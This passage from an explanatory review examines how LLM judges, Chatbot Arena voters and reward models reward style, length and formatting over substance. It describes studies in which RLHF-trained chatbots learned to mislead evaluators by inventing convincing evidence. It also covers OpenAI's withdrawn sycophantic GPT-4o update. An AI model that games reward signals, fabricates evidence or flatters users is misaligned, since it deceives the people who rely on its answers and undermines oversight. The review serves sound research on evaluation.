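The two people chose markdown 63% and 50% of the time and agreed on 53% of pairs, barely above chance. Soumik excluded a third volunteer who answered "Response 1" for every pair. With so few judgments, the human figure could be off by about 13 points either way. The differences for both Gemini models and Claude are larger than that, but the difference for Llama is less certain. The result is consistent with live votes on Chatbot Arena, where markdown has a small positive effect once the regression controls for length.

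The LLM judges' preference also varied with the subject. Across all 50 pairs, each judged in both orders, Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown every time for mathematics and factual questions. For creative writing, it had no preference, while GPT-4o preferred prose. Soumik suggests that headers and lists may help with technical material, so some of what he calls style bias could be a reasonable response to the task. The human sample was too small to show whether people make the same distinction.

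He tested the effects of padding and missing content separately. When one answer was a padded version of the other, Llama 3.3-70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the longer one, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. When one answer was a cut-off version of the other, every judge chose the complete one at least 88% of the time. LLM judges can therefore recognize a more complete answer, but some also reward padding.

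Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, examined which qualities decide an LLM judge's verdict. They had four LLM judges rate chatbots' answers on ArenaHard, an automated benchmark built from Arena prompts, both overall and on five criteria. Across the chatbots, the overall score had an average correlation of 0.999 with style, 0.963 with completeness, 0.881 with correctness, 0.727 with safety and 0.114 with conciseness. The first figure may overstate the role of style, since a judge that liked an answer overall might also have rated its style highly.

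Their second experiment gives better evidence because it changed the answers. Starting with the highest-scoring chatbot's answers, the researchers introduced one kind of flaw at a time and measured how much of its benchmark score it lost:

| Change to every answer | Score lost (%) |
|---|---|
| Blander wording | 8 |
| One important fact made wrong | 13 |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63 |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96 |

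An important factual error hurt an answer far less than shortening it did, even though the shortened answers were supposed to keep all the factual claims. This is a serious problem for a developer who trains a chatbot on an LLM judge's preferences, because extra length and politeness can more than make up for a mistake.

No people rated the altered answers, so the experiment can't show whether voters would be as forgiving as the LLM judge. Chiang and colleagues found that Arena voters sometimes overlook factual errors, but a comparison of rankings suggests that voters pay more attention to substance than the judge does. Feuer and colleagues compared the Arena and ArenaHard rankings of eight leading models with their results on HELM and LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. Arena scores correlated more strongly with both (0.68 and 0.65) than ArenaHard scores did (0.40 and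 0.51), though eight models are too few for precise figures.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 live votes

These comparisons used finished answers. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested transfer directly in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* by training chatbots on different reward models and letting the public vote on them on Chatbot Arena. The test was part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, a project to find out which tests of a reward model predict the popularity of the chatbot it trains.

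The researchers had Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, 7,000 of which came from Arena. Nine reward models each scored all the answers. For each reward model, the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer to every prompt with another answer picked at a random rank, treating the first as preferred and the second as rejected. They then used each reward model's pairs to train a separate copy of Llama with DPO. The training differed only in the reward model used.

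The nine chatbots then competed on Arena for six days in September 2024, along with the original and two other Llama models. Voters cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which. The researchers calculated the scores with and without controls for length and markdown. The next table shows each chatbot's gain over the original, which scored 1178 without the controls and 1177 with them. The last column shows how often the reward model agreed with the voter in a separate set of Arena battles where the voter had chosen the shorter answer.

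| Reward model | Gain in points | Gain with style control | Agreement when the shorter answer won (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | +38 | +32 | 55.8 |
| Athene-RM-8B | +31 | +26 | 54.0 |
| InternLM2-7B | +26 | +24 | 45.8 |
| OffsetBias | +22 | +20 | 54.0 |
| ArmoRM | +11 | +8 | 56.8 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | −2 | −6 | 54.7 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | −5 | −7 | 54.5 |
| InternLM2-20B | −5 | −7 | 52.4 |
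| Nemotron-4-340B | −6 | −7 | 62.7 |

Optimizing for a reward model won votes in some cases but not in others. The best chatbot gained 38 points, which gives it about 55% of the votes against the original. Of the nine chatbots, only the top four had intervals that didn't overlap with the original's. Several of the researchers had also developed the Athene reward models, which came first and second. The votes were blind, but the researchers chose the prompts and the training method.

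Style control, which adjusts for length and markdown, reduced the combined gain of the five chatbots that improved from 128 points to 110, so about 86% of it remained. This is evidence against the idea that training with reward models wins votes only by making answers longer and more heavily formatted. The remaining gain could come from better content, a friendlier tone or fewer refusals. The regression didn't include tone or refusals, and Frick and colleagues didn't report how accurate the nine chatbots' answers were, so the experiment can't separate these possibilities.

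A reward model that was less biased toward long answers didn't necessarily produce a more popular chatbot. Nemotron best predicted votes for the shorter answer, yet its chatbot finished last of the nine. InternLM2-7B was worst at predicting those votes, and its chatbot came third even with style control. Accuracy on all 16,038 Arena votes predicted the chatbots' scores better than any other measure of how well a reward model matched human preferences, and combining results from several kinds of prompts gave a correlation of about 0.8. The correlation would probably be lower for a new group of reward models, because there were only nine chatbots and many measures to choose from.

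The same votes give some support to copying. Always picking the longer answer would have matched 59.8% of the votes, excluding ties, and 56% to 63% of the labels in the training sets studied by Singhal and colleagues. Voters and annotators had a similar tendency to choose longer answers, so a reward model that learned it from one group would have been roughly right about the other. The similarity doesn't show that either group liked length for its own sake.

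Outside this experiment, Starling Beta also rose on Arena after training against a reward model. Arena did not yet control for style, so the model's longer answers may account for some of the rise.

### When optimization goes too far

Training against a reward model can improve outputs at first but make them worse if it goes too far. Stiennon and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, optimized summaries against a reward model to different degrees and had people compare the results. Mild optimization produced summaries that people liked better, but further optimization produced ones they liked less, even though the reward model predicted continued improvement.

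The Arena experiment offers only weak evidence of such a decline. Four of the nine chatbots scored below the original, but by at most 6 points and with overlapping intervals, so they may have been no worse. All nine had a single round of DPO on the original chatbot's answers, which Frick and colleagues acknowledge leaves less room for over-optimization than PPO or repeated rounds. Testing for a decline would require votes on several stages of the same training run, as in the experiment with summaries.

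Among these reward models, those that scored higher on RewardBench, a standard test, tended to produce chatbots with lower Arena scores. A developer who picked a reward model by its RewardBench score could have chosen one that won its chatbot no extra votes.

Frick and colleagues found clearer signs of over-optimization in questions with checkable answers. They had reward models select the best of up to 32 answers to questions testing mathematics, science, programming, general knowledge and instruction following. A larger set of answers is more likely to include a correct one, but also more likely to include a wrong one that the reward model scores highly. When the reward model InternLM2-7B chose among answers from Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, its selections were correct 56.5% of the time on average with the best number of answers for each benchmark, but only 46.2% of the time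 with all 32.

InternLM2-7B was also the reward model used to train the third most popular chatbot. That chatbot's answers to voters weren't necessarily less accurate, because the two tests used different chatbots and different amounts of selection. But a reward model that becomes a poor predictor of correctness under heavy selection can still train a chatbot that people prefer.

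## Whether style misled the voters or gave them what they wanted

Suppose a visitor to Arena votes for the longer, friendlier answer with the bulleted list. One view is that the visitor chose the better answer, because presentation is part of what makes an answer good. The other is that the visitor took presentation as a sign of quality and would have voted differently after checking the content.

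Lambert argues in a textbook chapter published by Manning that style gave voters what they wanted. He considers style inseparable from information, and points out that a retelling of familiar material can become a bestseller, as *Sapiens* did. He attributes Llama 3's high Arena scores to its more fun personality. If RLHF only made chatbots more fun, he writes, "that is delivered value". Arena's operators take a similar position. Chiang and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric" in a 2024 conference presentation, and voters can hardly be wrong about which answer satisfied them. Arena also describes preferences as subjective, diverse and complex.

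Readers often give good reasons for liking a chatbot's style. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), participants read fact-checking articles without knowing who had written them, and those who preferred the language model's articles praised their clear organisation, everyday language and calm tone. Raters in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) compared scientific texts with a language model's rewrites and tended to prefer the rewrites, especially for clarity and excitement, though in many cases they preferred the human original. Participants in the COVID-19 study also found the model's articles more objective and professional, which is less reassuring because readers can form that impression without checking the facts.

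Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data to AI developers, argues that style misled the voters. It claims that Arena's voters skim for two seconds, don't check facts, and reward length, bold headers and emoji even when the answer is false. The claim about emoji conflicts with a regression by Arena's operators, in which emoji won no extra votes.

Researchers could test whether style misled voters or gave them what they wanted by having them read both answers closely, check the facts and use the answer they chose, then seeing whether they would keep their votes. Voters would probably keep a vote for a funnier poem, but they would not keep one for confident but false medical advice. Most of the available experiments cover only part of this test and use people other than the original voters.

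### Judging Arena votes again

Surge AI examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its examples, the voter chose an answer with the false claim that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. In another, the voter preferred an answer that placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

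The examples are convincing, but the 52% figure is hard to interpret. Surge AI doesn't explain how it selected the votes, who judged them or how it counted ties. A judge can disagree with a vote by calling a tie, without thinking the voter chose the worse answer. If the judges had always picked a winner, 52% disagreement would be about what you'd expect if voters and judges both chose at random. That could happen if most of the answers were nearly equal in quality, and it wouldn't mean that voters usually chose the worse one.

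The Berkeley graduate students who fact-checked early battles agreed with the voters about 77% of the time on average, and with each other about 85%. If the voters had judged as the students did except for occasional mistakes, mistakes in about 11% of votes would produce that gap. This rough estimate includes mistakes unrelated to style, and it comes from models whose errors were probably easier to find than those of current models. Researchers could run a similar check on the Maverick battles that LMArena released, which involve a chatbot with a much stronger style.

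Voters on other sites do pay some attention. Huang and colleagues hid battles with one off-topic answer among the ordinary ones, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks in the first round and 161 of 167 in the second. But an off-topic answer is much easier to notice than a false date, and many of these voters were attending a conference on language models. Zhao, Rush and Goyal showed in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that a leaderboard's rankings can become unreliable even if only 10% of its votes come from apathetic or malicious visitors.

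Both sides have money at stake. Sacra's *Free user votes replace paid raters* contrasts Arena, whose visitors grade answers for free, with Scale AI and Mercor, which pay contractors and people with doctorates to do it. If developers stop trusting public votes, Surge AI and other companies that sell expert ratings benefit, and Arena loses because it sells evaluations based on those votes. Experiments by researchers who sell neither product are therefore especially useful.

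### Factual errors against short answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested what judges notice by planting mistakes in answers. They took 40 questions that needed no special knowledge, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write 12 versions of each answer. Some were correct, while others contained factual errors, spelling mistakes or the grammar of an intermediate learner of English. Each type came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The researchers checked the answers by hand and edited them where GPT-4 had failed to make the requested mistakes.

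Wu and Aji recruited 377 crowd workers in the United States, who compared the answers in pairs and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. A second group of 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged 200 of the 5,280 comparisons. Wu and Aji call this group experts, although its members did not specialize in the subjects of the questions. The table gives Elo ratings from both groups and from GPT-4 for six of the 12 types of answer.

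| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Correct with spelling mistakes, 100 words | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 |
| Correct with grammar mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

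The crowd workers rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, enough to win 58% of direct comparisons. One of the long answers recommended ten cups of coffee a day and at least five hours of Netflix as remedies for stress. The experts rated the short correct answers 137 points higher, enough to win 69% of the time.

The crowd workers noticed length about as well as the experts did, but they noticed falsehood much less. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points with the crowd and 133 with the experts. Major errors lowered a long answer's rating by only 66 points with the crowd but by 270 with the experts. Careless clicking alone doesn't explain the crowd's ratings, because random choices would have shrunk the effect of length too. The experts' ratings are uncertain, since some types of answer appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons.

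The experts' penalty for short answers also supports the first view. They read more closely than the crowd and caught more of the errors, but they still preferred 100-word answers to 50-word ones, perhaps because the longer answers contained more advice. If the crowd had read as closely, it probably would not have tolerated the false statements.

Wu and Aji then asked judges to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. Even when rating accuracy, the crowd gave short answers with major errors a rating of 955 and short correct answers 963. Telling people to consider accuracy evidently doesn't make them check it, so leaderboards may not be able to solve the problem by rewording the question.

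The crowd and the experts agreed barely more often than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.08. Wu and Aji included ties in the calculation, which lowers agreement. In earlier work they cite, language models and crowd workers agreed about 80% of the time without ties and 60% with them. Wu and Aji published the study at a conference in January 2025, but the answers and judges date from 2023. Crowd workers also judge questions that someone else chose, whereas an Arena visitor may know the subject or care about the answer.

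### Length, citations and trust

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured directly how length affects trust. In one experiment, 179 people saw questions from academic multiple-choice exams and a trivia quiz, each with a language model's answer, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The researchers varied how much confidence the wording expressed (low, medium or high) and whether the explanation was long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or missing, which left only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

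People trusted answers with long explanations most, those with short explanations less, and those with no explanation least. The Bayes factor for long against short explanations was 25, meaning the results were 25 times as probable if length affected trust as if it didn't. The extra text didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, where 0.5 is guessing.

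Reading more closely might not have helped these participants, since most lacked the knowledge to judge the explanations. On the multiple-choice questions, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. The researchers told participants in the trivia experiment not to look anything up, so the study doesn't show what people would have thought after checking. A long explanation can also help someone who wants to learn, and an estimate of correctness doesn't measure that benefit.

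*Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a smaller study, describes similar habits. Evaluators of chatbot answers associated longer answers with quality and considered brief ones vague and incomplete. They asked for reliable references, such as government websites, but gave answers with mediocre references good marks for credibility.

Length seems to lose some of its appeal when people read more closely, at least when the extra words say nothing new. Annotators in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, who had to justify their choices in writing, usually rejected padded answers. Bold text also had a much smaller advantage after longer conversations in the French data of Zilinskas and colleagues, though the voters had chosen to continue those conversations.

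Knowledgeable readers respond differently to citations. The search users studied by Miroyan and colleagues rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as ones that supported the claim. On SciArena, where the voters are researchers, Zhao and colleagues found a positive coefficient for supporting citations (0.155) and a negative one for irrelevant citations. The length coefficient was also lower, at 0.141 compared with 0.33 for the search users. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) reports that human judges of research answers preferred fewer but more varied citations, and marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list. Many ordinary visitors may simply count citations, while researchers check whether they support the claim, although the sites also differ in their questions and layout.

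### A chatbot trained on Arena votes

If voters reward answers that merely look correct, a reward model trained on their votes might teach a chatbot to look correct more often. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, now obsolete. They trained a reward model on Arena votes, then used PPO to train the chatbot to score well on it. The chatbot then answered two-choice questions about passages roughly 5,000 tokens long and argued for its choice.

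The researchers hired 35 people experienced in reading and question answering, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They had three minutes to judge whether each answer was right, and could consult the passage. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. The correct answers came from earlier readers who had no time limit.

After training, evaluators accepted the chatbot's answers 9.4 percentage points more often, but the answers were barely more accurate. On questions that the chatbot got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% after. They used the full three minutes both times, so they hadn't simply become less careful. Much of the increase in approval would presumably have disappeared if they had had unlimited time to read the passage.

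The trained chatbot's exploit transferred to people, but it involved persuasion more than formatting, and it didn't depend on emoji or a cheerful tone. Wen and colleagues found that the trained chatbot argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence than the original. In one case it made up economic statistics about open-access publishing, and the evaluator wrote that they supported the answer. The original chatbot also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical, and it sometimes switched sides halfway through an argument.

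More careful raters may not solve the problem if the reward model still learns what convinces them. Wen and colleagues trained another version of the chatbot with judgments of similar question-and-argument pairs from people who had no time limit and were told to do their best. Acceptance of wrong answers still rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the chatbot became more accurate and misled people far less often.

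The experiment gave evaluators a hard task with a single right answer and too little time to read everything. Many Arena prompts, such as a request for a limerick, have no right answer, so voters have little to be misled about.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

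OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. It thought that each change had looked beneficial on its own but that together they might have tipped the model into sycophancy. It also said the changes had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In an earlier statement, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

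*The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that a few testers found the model slightly "off" before its launch, but that OpenAI went ahead because tests with a small group of users had gone well. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI later promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

Immediate approval and later judgment differed in this case, but the users who clicked thumbs-up may have stayed happy with the flattery while others complained. The case shows that approval can be a poor guide to whether a model is good for its users, but it doesn't show that those who approved would have changed their minds.

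Thumbs-up feedback also differs from an Arena vote. A ChatGPT user rates one answer from a product they know, often in the middle of a personal conversation and, most importantly, without seeing an alternative. Flattery can earn a thumbs-up from someone who would have preferred a candid answer if they had seen one. Arena voters compare two answers without seeing the models' names, so, as Chen and colleagues note, reputation can't influence the vote.

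Comparing answers doesn't remove the main weakness, because Arena visitors also usually vote before acting on an answer. OpenAI's pre-launch tests included side-by-side comparisons as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and usage patterns, and the overall results still favoured the update. Some of the harm, such as encouraging someone's anger over many conversations, would rarely appear in a single Arena battle.

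Asking the same people again later comes closer to the test. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) followed users of language models for two weeks and collected ratings both immediately and later, using browsing records to remind participants what they had done in between. One participant discussed a school project with a chatbot, then consulted several research papers before rating the answer again. Some ratings changed, but participants' agreement with the answers stayed high. This doesn't support the idea that users generally regret their first impressions, though it doesn't prove that the answers were good either, since people may never discover an error.

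Few people would defend the withdrawn update as a matter of taste. Lambert thinks a more fun model delivers value, but in Interconnects he called the update "a slightly borked model". People can value a model's personality and still think training can push it too far.

### How a useful sign becomes an exploit

Voters who rely on style can be making a sensible guess, but that guess can stop working after developers train models on their votes. Suppose that half of all answers to how-to questions are good and half are poor, and that 60% of the good ones contain a numbered list, compared with 40% of the poor ones. A voter who can't judge the content picks the answer with the list if only one has it, and otherwise picks at random. If one answer is good and the other is poor, this voter picks the good one 60% of the time, which is better than chance.

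Now one developer trains its chatbot to put a list in every answer, without making the answers any better. Half of its rivals' answers still have no list, so the chatbot's win rate rises from 50% to 75%. When one answer in its battles is good and the other is poor, voters now pick the good one only 55% of the time. If every developer does the same, all the answers contain lists, the chatbot loses its advantage, and voters pick the good answer only half the time. Voters follow the same rule throughout, but it stops being useful because training has removed the link between lists and quality. Real voters respond much more weakly to lists, but the mechanism is the same.

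*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which introduces an open set of human preference data, reports how a chatbot learned style in preference training. Its English reward model was trained on data in which annotators tended to prefer longer answers. A chatbot trained with that reward model used substantially more headers, bold text and lists, and the researchers concluded that training had exploited a preference already present in the reward model.

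A feature of style can keep some of its value after every chatbot has learned it. Clear headings still help people find what they need, and a joke can still be funny. Length, citations and confident wording are easier to exploit because people often take them as signs of research or accuracy without checking.

How confident a chatbot sounds can also become a better guide to whether it is right. Steyvers and colleagues reanalyzed their participants' estimates, keeping only those where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared when the model was likely to be wrong. In that subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than they had been with the models' ordinary explanations. A chatbot that learned to sound sure every time would remove this benefit.
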